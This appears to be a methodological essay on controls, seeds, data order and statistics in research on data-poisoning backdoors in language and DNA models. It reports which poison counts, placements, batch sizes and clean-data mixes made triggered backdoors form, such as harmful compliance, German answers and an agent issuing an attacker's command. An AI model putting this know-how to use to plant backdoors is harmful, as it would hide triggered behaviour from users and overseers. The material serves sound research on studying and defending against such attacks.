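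Training on harmful answers alone could make a model more compliant in general, and a high ASR would then be poor evidence of a backdoor. With the matched refusals, the model can fit its training data only by treating requests with and without the trigger differently. The team picked one poisoned model at random for closer study. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, none of those with no trigger, and 7% of those with a near-trigger, so the backdoor was fairly but not perfectly precise.

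The number of poisoned examples again largely determined the attack success rate, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They ran five experiments per setting and highlighted the median. Each run made a single pass over the data in batches of 32, so the largest runs had about 3,100 steps and the smallest about 31. The learning rate was constant in the main runs, so the longer ones did not have a different schedule. Neither the extra data nor the extra steps seems to have mattered much, unless they had opposite effects that cancelled out.

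Because of the matching, the number of refusals rose with the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore can't show how much of an increase in attack success rate (ASR) came from the additional poisoned examples and how much from the additional refusals. A researcher would have to vary the two numbers separately to find out.

Other settings also affected the required count. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's public service, to switch from English to German after a trigger. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the ASR passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. But when they varied the learning rate by a factor of 16 on the smallest dataset, the number needed ranged from 20 at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest. That part of the study also included runs with no poisoned examples. The near-constant count therefore holds for fixed training settings,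 and two studies with different learning rates could find different counts for the same attack.

The position of the poison in the training run also affects the outcome, even when the count, the rate and the learning rate are fixed. With the Llama model, poison spread evenly through fine-tuning worked best. When the team put it all at the beginning, the harmless training that followed mostly removed the backdoor. When they put it all at the end, 100 poisoned examples were enough but 20 were not. If the learning rate fell during the run, poison at the end did little because the updates had become too small. Matching a clean run to a poisoned run on every dataset total therefore does not control for the position of the poison.

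### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can strengthen a poison's effect as well as dilute it. Clarke and colleagues found several cases in which the poison had little or no effect until they added clean data.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed one copy of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for prompts that contained a trigger name. The lists contained no German, but fine-tuning on such outputs can pass a trait from one copy of a model to another, which is called subliminal learning. A second copy, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for prompts with other names or none. After fine-tuning on the mixture, the model gave German answers to 72.0% of ordinary questions that contained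 the trigger name and to none that lacked it.

Every run made ten passes over its data, so training on the mixture also took about twenty times as many steps. The team used further runs to separate the effect of the mixture from the effect of the extra steps. Where the paper does not give step counts or passes, the figures below are calculated from the batch size of 128.

| Training data | Passes | Steps | German answers to the trigger name |
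|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned | 10 | about 400 | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean | 10 | 8,210 | 72.0% |
| 5,000 poisoned | about 205 | 8,210 | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned | 10 | 7,820 | at most 4.0% |
| 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean | 1 | 8,204 | 84.0% |

Training on the same 5,000 examples for 8,210 steps had no effect, so the extra steps alone do not explain the German answers. However, the model went through this small dataset about 205 times, which might have prevented it from learning anything general. The run with 100,000 different poisoned examples removes most of that doubt, because it had nearly as many steps as the mixture and only ten passes, and it still produced almost no German. The model trained on the much larger mixture saw each example only once, so it did not need repetition. Clarke and colleagues ran the equal-steps control only for their largest mixture,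 so the effects of clean data and extra steps cannot be separated at intermediate amounts of clean data.

They also kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned, so the number of passes and training steps stayed fixed too. German answers to the trigger name rose from 0% with no poison to 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, then fell back to 0% when all of it was. A researcher who tested this poison without clean data would wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

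Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples are ambiguous by themselves. The task, continuing a list of numbers, always appears together with the trigger name, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. The clean examples have the task without the name and without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In a simple regression model of this idea, the share of the trait that the model connects with the trigger is

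L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value of q is 1 if the clean examples are the same prompts without the trigger, and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c represent the resistance during training to connecting the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. The resistance is greater for the trigger, which is a small part of the prompt. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the share is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

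The experiments followed the same pattern. When the team replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the model gave no German answers. This may also explain why extra clean data did so little in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues. They added ordinary harmless requests but kept the number of refusals, which were the contrasting examples, equal to the number of poisoned examples. The regression is only a sketch, and it does not explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned examples without any clean data.

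It also does not account for batch size, which affected the results. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, batches of 64 or fewer never produced a German answer, even though these runs had more steps than the others. At a batch size of 256, where each batch contained slightly more than one poisoned example on average, two of the three runs peaked at 24%. One poisoned example per batch cannot be a general requirement, since the 250 documents in the 13B pretraining runs were spread far more thinly. Still, these results are a reason to be careful about changing the batch size to equalise the steps.

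### Controls of different strength

Clarke and colleagues repeated the finding with other kinds of data, but their controls do not all rule out the same things. In one experiment, the poisoned examples answered requests for a bird species with names that have gone out of use since the nineteenth century. The poisoning was meant to make the model answer unrelated questions like someone from that century whenever the trigger name was present. Gemma-3-4b-it did so in 77.3% of its answers after training on 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples, and in 7.7% after training on 100 poisoned and 20,500 clean examples for the same number of steps.

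This control shows that a long run on mostly clean data is not enough. It does not test whether the 600 poisoned examples would have worked alone with longer training. The equal-steps control ruled out that explanation in the German experiment. Other runs with a fixed total of 5,000 examples partly address this question. The rate was at most 4.9% when 60% or more of the data was poisoned, although those runs used at least 3,000 poisoned examples rather than 600.

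An experiment with an image classifier was a stronger test because every run had 1,500 training steps. The poisoned images were handwritten digits of some kinds, each with a small mark and a wrong label, and the experiment tested whether the mark would also mislead the network on other kinds of digit. Adding 9,000 clean digits of the poisoned kinds raised the error rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. Because the number of steps was fixed, the network trained on each poisoned image only about 8 times instead of 38, which should have weakened the attack, if it had any effect. Adding the same number of clean digits of the other kinds lowered the error rate to 6.2%. That run is a control for the amount of clean data, since it adds as many images but no clean digits of the poisoned kinds to contrast with the marked ones.

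When comparing kinds of clean data, the team could use the same seed in both runs. In the bird experiment, they compared clean answers that gave the modern names of the same birds with clean answers that gave other names still in use. The modern names led to a higher rate in all 12 same-seed comparisons with Gemma-3-4b-it. If the kind of name made no difference, each comparison would be equally likely to go either way, and all 12 would go this way about once in 4,096 tries.

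The bird experiment calls for more caution because Clarke and colleagues excluded any run in which the model showed the nineteenth-century behaviour in 10% or more of its answers to prompts without a name. When they varied the poison rate, this rule removed four Qwen3-8B runs and no Gemma runs. The rule is defensible if the aim is to study backdoors that stay hidden. But it uses one cell of the four-cell control to decide which runs count, so the remaining runs look more specific to the trigger than the full set would. The team marked the excluded runs in their plots, so readers can judge how much the rule matters.

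They also had to select results the same way for the clean baseline and the poisoned models. In an experiment on misaligned answers, they tested each model after each of five training passes and reported the pass with the highest rate of misaligned answers under the trigger. Choosing the highest of five noisy measurements raises the result even if training has had no effect. Models trained only on clean examples scored 5.4% at their best pass, compared with 4.3% for the model before fine-tuning. Models trained on the most effective mixtures reached 15.7%, which is more fairly compared with the 5.4%, because both figures were selected the same way. The backdoor in these models also responded to more than its exact trigger. A system prompt that resembled the trigger but had not appeared in training brought out 9.5% to 10.7% misaligned answers, about twice the rate before fine-tuning.

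### Borrowed baselines

Training a separate clean model for every poisoned one is expensive, so researchers often use a model that already exists. For a fine-tuning experiment, the obvious candidate is the original model before fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues compared one of their poisoned Llama models with both the original and a model they had fine-tuned on the same number of examples without poison. They used 100 questions from each of four tests: three that measure knowledge and reasoning, and XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful.

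| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

On ARC-Easy, the poisoned model scores 20 points lower than the original model and 25 points higher than the unpoisoned fine-tuned model. Anyone who used only the original as a baseline would blame the poison for a loss that fine-tuning causes even without poison. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the loss to answer format, since the fine-tuning data had taught the models to answer in free text and the tests asked for a letter. They suggest that the poisoned model kept more of its ability because its training data were more varied. If they followed their matching rule, the poisoned dataset contained 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals,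 and the unpoisoned dataset had neither. In that case, the comparison shows the combined effect of both additions, based on one model per condition.

Reusing a checkpoint's published scores as the baseline can also mislead. When Souly and colleagues poisoned a late checkpoint of Pythia, an open model, they first reran the benchmarks on the original. On a test of logical reasoning, the original scored 23.0%, compared with a published score of 21.5%. The poisoned model scored 22.0%, so poisoning would appear to slightly improve performance against the published score but slightly reduce it against the rerun. Measuring both models in the same way removed the difference in testing procedure that had changed the sign of this small effect.

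Researchers may also train one clean model and compare many poisoned ones with it, as Hu and colleagues did at each model size in their study of agentic backdoors. Shu and colleagues list 16 poisoned models for each of three sizes and give a single set of clean scores per size, apparently from one run. One of their measures is how closely a model's answers resemble reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the smallest size, the clean model scored 0.55, and all eight models poisoned to mention a brand scored between 0.56 and 0.60. Learning to mention a brand should hardly make a model's answers more like the references, so the clean run may have scored low by chance. If it did, all eight comparisons are off by the same amount.

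Adding poisoned runs cannot make up for having only one clean run. If results vary between runs with variance σ², the difference between the average of k poisoned runs and one clean run has variance σ²(1 + 1/k). With 16 poisoned runs, this is 1.06σ², and adding more cannot bring it below σ². Averaging 16 clean runs as well would reduce it to 0.125σ².

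## Holding seeds and data order fixed

Even with the same seed, the clean and poisoned runs may train on different clean data or see it in a different order. The seed fixes the random numbers, but their effect depends on the rest of the program, and adding poison can change the order of the clean data in ways that are easy to miss.

### Inserting poison and substituting it

For example, a dataset might have six windows, A to F, where a window is one fixed-length training example, like OLMo's chunks of 2,048 tokens. The program reads them in batches of two, and a researcher wants a poisoned window, P, to come right after A.

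| Design | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | AB | CD | EF | none |
| P inserted after A | AP | BC | DE | F |
| P substituted for B | AP | CD | EF | none |

Inserting P pushes every later window back by one place, so all three batches change. The program does not shuffle here, so no seed could have prevented this. In a run of 10,000 batches, one window inserted near the start would change the contents of almost all of them.

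Slot substitution puts the poisoned window P in the place of the clean window B and leaves every other position unchanged, so only one batch differs. The drawback is that the poisoned model never trains on B. The program also has to discard B, because if it fills each free slot with the next unused clean window, B will appear in the second batch and the substitution becomes an insertion.

### Less visible leaks

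Most training programs shuffle their data, and adding one window can rearrange the whole dataset even with the same seed, because the result of a shuffle depends on the number of items. Suppose a program picks the first window by multiplying a random number between 0 and 1 by the number of windows and rounding up. If the random number is 0.6, the program picks the fourth of six windows but the fifth of seven.

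Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large language models, numbers the windows from zero up to the size of the dataset and shuffles the numbers, according to NVIDIA's *core.datasets.gpt_dataset*. It also lists each document once for every planned pass over the data. Planning an extra pass may therefore change the data order from the first batch onwards.

Adding a poisoned document can also change how the clean text is divided into training windows. The data loader in Huawei's machine-learning framework MindSpore follows Megatron's method: it shuffles whole documents, joins them end to end, cuts the text at regular intervals and then shuffles the resulting windows. If a researcher adds a poisoned document of 1,680 tokens, every later cut falls 1,680 tokens earlier in the clean text. The two runs then have almost no windows in common, even if the number of windows is the same. Replacing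 a clean document with a poisoned one avoids this shift only if both have the same number of tokens.

Different parts of a program may also draw from the same stream of random numbers. If the poisoned run uses one number to choose a slot for P and the clean run skips that choice, every later random choice will use different numbers in the two runs. Testing can have the same effect. In PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, the standard data loader takes a number from the main generator each time it starts reading a dataset, unless the researcher supplies a separate generator (*torch.utils.data*, 2025). Pausing only the poisoned run to measure its attack success rate could therefore change the random choices in the rest of its training.

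The opposite problem is forgetting to seed a random number generator. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018) gives separate commands for seeding PyTorch, Python and NumPy, a numerical library that many data loaders use. If a researcher seeds only PyTorch, a NumPy shuffle can still change between runs.

The number of data-loading workers, the processes that prepare batches in parallel, can also affect the data order. If the program can look up any window by its position, PyTorch's main process chooses the order and the number of workers has no effect. But if the data arrives as a stream, the researcher has to divide it among the workers. In one of PyTorch's examples, each worker gets a consecutive block. Dividing the six clean windows this way gives the following orders.

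| Workers | Batches in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | AB, CD, EF |
| 2 | AB, DE, C, F |
| 3 | AB, CD, EF |

With two workers, each worker gets three windows and groups them into one full batch and one batch with a single window. The loader then takes batches from the workers in turn. With three workers, the windows happen to come out in their original order.

Data-loading workers can affect the results even when they don't change the data order. Each worker has its own seed, so any random changes made to examples during loading depend on which worker handles which batch. In *Large differences in training runs depending on worker number*, a discussion on PyTorch's forum, a contributor pointed to how batches are divided among workers as an explanation for such differences. PyTorch also has a setting that returns batches as soon as they are ready, which can make their order depend on each worker's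 speed.

Researchers can avoid most of these leaks by building the clean order once, saving it as a list of windows, and substituting poison into that list. Random choices about the poison should use a separate random number generator. NVIDIA's *megatron datasets* similarly recommends that any dataset needing random numbers create its own generator, because reseeding the shared one can cause problems when a model is split across several chips.

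### The DNA-model study

Koilakos and colleagues describe their controls in unusual detail. In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, they reported pretraining only for a 100M-parameter variant of Evo 2, a language model for DNA. They later added an 800M-parameter GENERator model, which has a different design.

| | Evo 2 variant | GENERator |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100M | 800M |
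| DNA letters per token | 1 | 6 |
| Tokens per window | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Windows per batch | 288 | 192 |
| Optimiser steps | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Training tokens | about 23.6 billion | about 22 billion |
| Seed for the model | 1234 | 1337 |
| Seed for the poison | 42 | 42 |
| Seed for the test prompts | 123 | 123 |

Each design had a clean baseline and one poisoned model for each of three triggers. Two triggers were short patterns that occur in nature: a promoter motif, found near the start of genes, and a binding-site motif, where a particular protein attaches to DNA. The third was a sequence that appears nowhere in the training data.

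The model seed sets the starting weights, the shuffling and any dropout. The poison seed determines which slots receive poison and which poisoned windows go into them. Because it is separate from the model seed, placing the poison does not use up random numbers needed for the clean data. Each poisoned window also has its own seed, which fixes the trigger's position in the window.

Koilakos and colleagues changed the data loaders to use slot substitution. For GENERator, the loader always assembles a complete clean batch, and the program then overwrites some of its windows with poison. The overwritten windows are discarded, so later windows keep their positions. For Evo 2, the loader draws on separate clean and poisoned datasets. The team reports that all runs use the same clean windows at every step, except those replaced by poison. They have published the code, so other researchers can check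 that the loader skips each displaced window rather than postponing it.

The researchers made the poison from real DNA that they had kept out of the clean training data. In each window, they put in the trigger, overwrote the letters after it with the planted output, and left the rest alone. A poisoned model therefore never trains on both an altered and an unaltered copy of the same window. However, the held-out DNA for Evo 2 came only from eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi, while the clean data also included bacteria and viruses, so substituting the poison slightly changed the mix of species. A placebo run that substituted the same windows without altering them could have controlled for this.

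The Evo 2 test prompts also came from the same held-out batches as the poison. A poisoned model might therefore have trained on DNA close to that in some of the prompts, DNA that the clean model had never seen. Using separate genomes for the poison and the prompts would have ruled this out. This weakness is minor because familiarity with the surrounding DNA could not have taught a model the planted output.

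For GENERator, the team also used a blocklist to remove natural occurrences of the triggers from the training data. There were 462 occurrences of the promoter motif, 2 of the binding-site motif and none of the third trigger. They combined the blocklists for all three triggers and used the combined list for the clean model and every poisoned model. If they had removed only each model's own trigger, the clean datasets would have differed between models in content and probably in length, and the shuffles could have differed too. They used no blocklist for Evo 2, where they counted only 20 occurrences across the three triggers.

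### Which backdoors formed

Five of the six backdoors formed. The team tested checkpoints throughout training and compared the attack success rate (ASR) with the share of poisoned windows among all those the model had been trained on so far. No backdoor worked detectably when that share was below about 0.35%.

| Trigger | Share of poison at which ASR passed 80%, Evo 2 | Share of poison at which ASR passed 80%, GENERator |
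|---|---|---|
| Binding-site motif | about 0.6% | about 0.55% |
| Promoter motif | between 0.63% and 0.76% | never |
| Sequence absent from the data | about 0.69% | about 0.80% |

Poisoning did not measurably worsen the models' predictions on ordinary DNA, but the backdoors were not very precise. With one letter of the trigger changed, the binding-site motif still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 40% in Evo 2 and 54% in GENERator, and the absent sequence had an ASR of 26% in Evo 2 and 86% in GENERator. With two letters changed, the rates fell to 8% in Evo 2 and 27% in GENERator for the motif, and to 0% and 49% for the absent sequence.

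Koilakos and colleagues conclude that models learn some triggers more easily than others, with the binding-site motif the easiest and the absent sequence the hardest. The order was the same in both designs, which gives this conclusion some support. However, the absent sequence was paired with a more complicated planted output than the natural motifs were, so the model might have needed more examples to learn the output rather than the trigger.

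The team attributed the promoter motif's failure in GENERator to the motif's very common last token. The blocklist supports this explanation by ruling out another, that natural copies of the whole trigger had weakened the association. But a common last token cannot be enough to stop a backdoor. All three backdoors formed in Evo 2, where every trigger ends in a single-letter token, which is far more common than any six-letter token.

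GENERator's tokenizer splits the promoter motif into only two tokens, so only the first token distinguishes the motif from the many other places where the second occurs. This may also be part of the reason. A direct test would be to replace only the second token with a rare one and retrain the model.

### Identical inputs, different weights

Koilakos and colleagues describe their clean and poisoned GENERator runs as "bit-identical outside the poisoned slots". This is true of the inputs, but the weights can be identical only until the first substitution.

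Let w be the weights of the clean model and w′ those of the poisoned one. Suppose that P replaces B in a batch of n windows, that this is the first poison in the run, and that the optimiser simply moves the weights against the average gradient. A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest. After this step, the two models differ by

w′ − w = −(η/n) [g(P) − g(B)]

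where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient for one window. At the next step, both models receive the same batch, but the program calculates the gradients from different weights and generally gets different updates. The runs therefore stay apart even if no more poison arrives.

The optimisers in this study keep running averages of past gradients, so one poisoned window influences later updates as well. They also shrink the whole update when the gradient is too large, so a poisoned window can change how far the clean windows in its own batch move the weights.

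Checkpoints saved before the first substitution should match exactly, so researchers can use them to check the pairing. If they don't match, either the data order differs between the runs or the arithmetic is not deterministic. If the poison made up 1% of all windows in an Evo 2 run, the team's schedule would place the first poisoned window at about step 59 of 10,000, so researchers could find the problem after less than 1% of the training.

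Because the first substitution comes so early, the models can also diverge for nearly the whole run, and the exact proportions of poisoned data at which the backdoors appeared could depend on that divergence.

### A dose-response curve from one run

Koilakos and colleagues avoided a separate pretraining run for each dose by increasing the amount of poison as training went on and treating successive checkpoints as successive doses. In the Evo 2 runs, the model has seen Nf² poisoned windows after a fraction f of training, where N is the total number of poisoned windows, so half of the poison arrives in the last 29% of training. GENERator's schedule also rose unevenly, to a target of 2%.

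If T is the total number of windows in the run, the model has seen fT windows of all kinds by that point. The share of poison so far is

Nf² / fT = (N/T) f

The dose in the Evo 2 curves is therefore exactly proportional to training time, so plots of ASR against dose and against time differ only in the scale of the horizontal axis.

The learning rate changes over the same period. In the Evo 2 runs, it fell smoothly to a tenth of its peak after a short warm-up. The table gives approximate values for an Evo 2 run with 1% poison overall.

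| Training completed | Share of poison so far | Poisoned windows so far | Learning rate, as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25% | 1,800 | 87% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 7,200 | 55% |
| 75% | 0.75% | 16,200 | 23% |
| 100% | 1.00% | 28,800 | 10% |

If a backdoor appeared between the second and third rows, one run could not show whether the cause was the higher share of poison, the larger number of poisoned windows, the extra training or the lower learning rate.

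The revised paper acknowledges part of the problem. Late poison has less clean training after it to weaken its effect, so Koilakos and colleagues regard their schedule as favourable to the attacker and their doses as lower bounds. But the curve could also overstate the dose needed, for two reasons. The late poison arrives when the learning rate is low, and Souly and colleagues found that poison at the end of fine-tuning did little under a falling learning rate. A full run at a constant 0.5% would also contain 14,400 poisoned windows, twice as many as the halfway checkpoint in the table has seen, and might form a backdoor that the checkpoint lacks.

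There is direct evidence that dose and training time are not interchangeable, although for a different outcome. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained separate models at different poison rates and compared each with a clean model at the same point in training. They measured how much the poison worsened predictions on clean text:

Δ(ε, t) = [perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model] − 1

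ε is the poison rate and t is the training time. At any given t, Δ was roughly Cεᵃ, with constants C and a fitted to the results. But in a 774M model, C and a both changed steadily during training, so the same poison rate did different amounts of damage at different stages. Halder and colleagues studied general quality at higher poison rates than most backdoor research uses, so their results do not show which way the DNA thresholds would move.

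Koilakos and colleagues used separate runs for different doses in fine-tuning. They built nine datasets of 50,000 sequences, each with the same number of sequences from the targeted regions and from elsewhere, and varied only how many of the targeted ones they poisoned. Every run made one pass over its data, so the amount of training and the learning-rate schedule were the same at every dose. This makes the fine-tuning curve better evidence about the effect of dose than the pretraining curves.

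For pretraining, a check that would take less compute is one more run with a different final dose. If the first run ends at 1% poison and the second at 2%, the first reaches 0.5% halfway through training and the second a quarter of the way through. Dose is the better explanation if the backdoor appears at the same dose in both runs, and training time is the better explanation if it appears at the same point in training.

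### One seed or several

Koilakos and colleagues did not repeat any pretraining condition with another seed. All the Evo 2 runs used one model seed and all the GENERator runs used another, but both sets of runs used the same poison seed.

They repeated only one experiment over seeds, using a simple classifier that predicted which variants of a human gene are harmful from features of the unpoisoned 7B Evo 2 model. They poisoned the classifier by reversing some of the labels for one region of the gene, and ran each dose with ten seeds, which determined the labels to reverse. They measured AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful variant above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

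Reversing every label in the target region lowered its average AUROC from 0.849 to 0.415, while another region's fell only from 0.849 to 0.791. Because every label was reversed, the seed did not affect which labels were poisoned, so the ten repeats provide little information about random variation in the attack. They also do not measure variation between pretraining runs.

Using two model designs partly substitutes for repeated runs. Backdoors formed in both, despite different seeds, data and architectures, so the general finding does not depend on one lucky run. But a difference such as 0.69% versus 0.80% for the same trigger could come from the design, the seed or the poison schedule.

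Using the same fixed seed for the clean and poisoned runs makes them easier to compare because they begin with the same random choices, but it gives the difference between them, Δ(s), for only one seed s. Giving the two runs different seeds would lose this pairing and reveal little about other seeds. It is better to repeat the whole pair with new seeds, using the same seed for both runs in each pair.

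Separate seeds also let researchers choose which source of chance to vary.

| Question | Keep the same | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Does the effect depend on the starting weights? | data order, poison and its slots | weight seed, in both runs of each pair |
| Does it depend on the order of the clean data? | starting weights, poison and its slots | shuffling seed, in both runs of each pair |
| Does it depend on where the poison falls? | starting weights, clean order, poisoned examples | placement seed, in the poisoned runs only |
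| Does it depend on chance in testing? | the trained models | seeds for prompts and for sampling answers |

Testing different positions for the poisoned examples in the training order takes fewer training runs than varying the starting weights or the order of the clean data, because one clean run can serve as the baseline for every position. Researchers using the DNA team's setup would first need to split its model seed into two, because it controls both the starting weights and the shuffling.

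New seeds also need to be independent. Suppose a program seeds each worker with the run's seed plus the worker's number, counting from zero. With run seeds 1 and 2, the second worker of the first run and the first worker of the second run both get seed 2, so they produce the same random numbers. PyTorch makes such overlaps unlikely by adding the worker's number to a large, randomly drawn base seed.

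### What a paper must record

Formulas and seeds in a paper are easy to get wrong. The first version of the DNA paper gave a rate of adding poison that was half the rate implied by its own formula for the cumulative total, so anyone who used it would have planted half as much poison as intended. The revised version corrects the error.

The safest record is the order itself, as a list of which window filled each slot. For the 2.88 million windows in one Evo 2 run, at eight bytes each, the list would take up about 23 megabytes. To rebuild the order without such a list, other researchers need the inputs to the program that produced it. For Megatron's standard dataset, NVIDIA's *datasets package* names five: the dataset, the part of it used for training, the number of samples, the window length and the seed. A poisoning experiment needs more:

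- the exact version of the clean data, including the order of the documents, any filtering or blocklist, and the proportions in which the program mixes different sources
- the tokeniser, the window length, and the rules for joining documents and handling leftover text
- the number of windows and passes that the researchers requested, even if they stopped the run early
- the batch size, the number of chips, and how the program divides each batch among them
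- the number of data-loading workers, how they divide the data, and whether batches must arrive in order
- every seed, with the generator it starts and the choices it controls
- the version of the training code and of the libraries that generate random numbers or load data
- the poisoned examples, the slot that each one fills, and the clean window that it replaces
- any restart during training, with the position in the data where the run resumed and any batches that it skipped or repeated

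## Variation between runs and how many are needed

A complete record lets another team repeat a pair of runs, but one pair shows the poison's effect for only one seed. To find out how strong an attack usually is, researchers have to train with other seeds and see how much the result changes.

Some prompts also bring out a planted behaviour more readily than others, so the choice of prompts adds to the noise from sampling answers. Testing one model on more prompts, with more answers to each, reduces both sources of noise but doesn't show how much a model from another training run would differ.

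### A tiny p-value from two models

Suppose a researcher trains one clean and one poisoned model and tests each on 10,000 prompts. The clean model gives harmful answers to 5.0% of them and the poisoned model to 6.5%. If both models had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would occur about five times in a million.

The two models almost certainly differ, but the poison may not be the reason. Suppose the clean model's rate varies across training seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Two clean models trained with different seeds would then differ by at least 1.5 points about 30% of the time. Testing on a million prompts would make the p-value far smaller, but it would barely change how often two clean models differ by that much.

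As in the DNA-model study, the test treats only the prompts as a sample. For a claim about what the poison does in training, each training run counts as one observation, and the researcher has only one run per condition. Treating the prompts as if they were separate runs is a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) points out that a result from one checkpoint of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, may not hold for the training procedure that produced the checkpoint. The team released 25 BERT models that differ in their starting weights and data shuffling, along with a statistical method called the Multi-Bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results already collected. The Multi-Bootstrap resamples both the models and the test examples, so its estimates account for both kinds of variation. It needs more than one model,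 because resampling a single model can't show how much results vary between runs.

If a researcher tests each of n runs on its own set of m prompts, the variance of the average result is

B/n + W/(nm)

where B is the variance between the runs' true rates and W is the variance between prompts within a run. Extra prompts shrink only the part that contains W, while extra runs shrink both.

### Three seeds in the agentic backdoor study

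Hu and colleagues pretrained 36 models with poison at a rate of 0.1%, using three seeds for each combination of three model sizes, two triggers and two ways of writing the poison. They also trained one clean model per size. After SFT and DPO, every model went through reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The planted behaviour was to issue a particular harmful command.

One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in text the agent reads. The other was a feature of ordinary file paths, which a user's own request might contain. The results below are for poison that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose, because it worked much better than poison written as example conversations. Each result is the mean over three seeds after all post-training, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

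| Model size | ASR, rare-string trigger | ASR, file-path trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) |
| 1.7B | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) |
| 4B | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) |

The clean models never issued the command, with or without a trigger. One clean run per size is enough to establish that the backdoor exists, because the command contains an arbitrary web address that the attacker chose, and an unpoisoned model would have no way of learning it. Without that detail, a zero from one clean run would be weak statistical evidence about other clean runs, since a behavior that occurs in a third of them could easily be absent from one. Measuring the backdoor's strength requires the poisoned runs.

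For the rare-string trigger, the team also tested the three 4B models on the same 1,000 tasks with the trigger at a random position. A prompt counted as a success if any of its 32 answers contained the command. The mean ASR was 12.5%, with a range of 1.9% to 22.4%, which implies that the third model scored about 13.2% and that the standard deviation was about 10 points. When the team counted answers individually, the mean was 2.7% and the range was 0.1% to 5.0%.

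Very little of this spread comes from the choice of prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a true rate of 12.5%, sampling the prompts gives one model's ASR a standard error of about 1 point. The standard error of the three-run mean is about 5.9 points. Ten times as many prompts would barely change it, while doubling the number of runs would lower it to about 4.2. The same 4B run also scored highest of the three on both versions of the test, with 22.4% on one and 20.0% on the other.

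Drawing 32 answers for each of 1,000 prompts gives far less information than 32,000 independent observations would. In that strongest run, on the main version of the test, 4.0% of answers contained the command. If every prompt had the same 4.0% chance on each attempt, about 73% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 20.0% did. Those 200 prompts produced it about six times each on average.

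Hu and colleagues do not say what their seeds changed. They could have changed any of the starting weights, the data order, the placement of the poison and the random choices in post-training. Post-training cannot account for all of the spread, because the models already differed before it began. With the file-path trigger, the three 4B models had a mean ASR of 30.2% at the end of pretraining, with a range of 1.3% to 85.0%, which means two of them scored below 5%. After SFT, all three scored between 83.8% and 97.7%.

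The team attributes the generally low scores after pretraining to the models not having learned the chat format used in the test. That doesn't explain why one run scored so high without it. A researcher who measured ASR only at that stage, with one seed, could have reported a low or a high ASR, depending on the seed.

### What three runs can pin down

A confidence interval shows how precisely the runs locate the average over all possible seeds. The usual 95% interval for a mean is

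mean ± t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation among the n runs and t is a multiplier that depends on n. For large samples, t is about 2. For three runs it is 4.30, because three values also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. With the figures from the random-position test, the interval runs from about −13% to 38%.

A negative ASR is impossible, so the formula's assumption that results follow a bell curve fits badly here. One remedy is to convert each ASR to log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures, and calculate the interval on that scale. This gives a range of about 0.3% to 76%. Neither interval casts doubt on the backdoor's existence, because the evidence for it does not depend on averages. But both intervals are so wide that the three runs give very little information about the backdoor's typical strength.

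Hu and colleagues report the lowest and highest results from the three runs, which accurately describes those runs but is not a confidence interval. If the runs are independent, there is a one-in-four chance that all three fall on the same side of the median of all possible runs, so that the range misses it. A fourth run has an even chance of landing inside the range of the first three, since it has a one-in-four chance of being the lowest of the four and the same chance of being the highest. The range also tends to widen as researchers add runs, whereas a confidence interval narrows. In charts that combine several triggers or poison designs, the team's shaded bands cover variation across those as well as across seeds, so a wide band does not necessarily mean that results varied much between seeds.

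Three runs can still support a comparison between conditions if the difference is large enough. Suppose two conditions have three runs each, and every run in one scores higher than every run in the other. If the conditions made no difference, this would happen one time in 20 in a given direction, or one time in ten in either direction. A test based only on the ranking of the runs therefore cannot reach the usual 5% threshold with three runs per condition unless the researcher predicted the direction. With four runs per condition, a result like this in either direction would happen by chance one time in 35.

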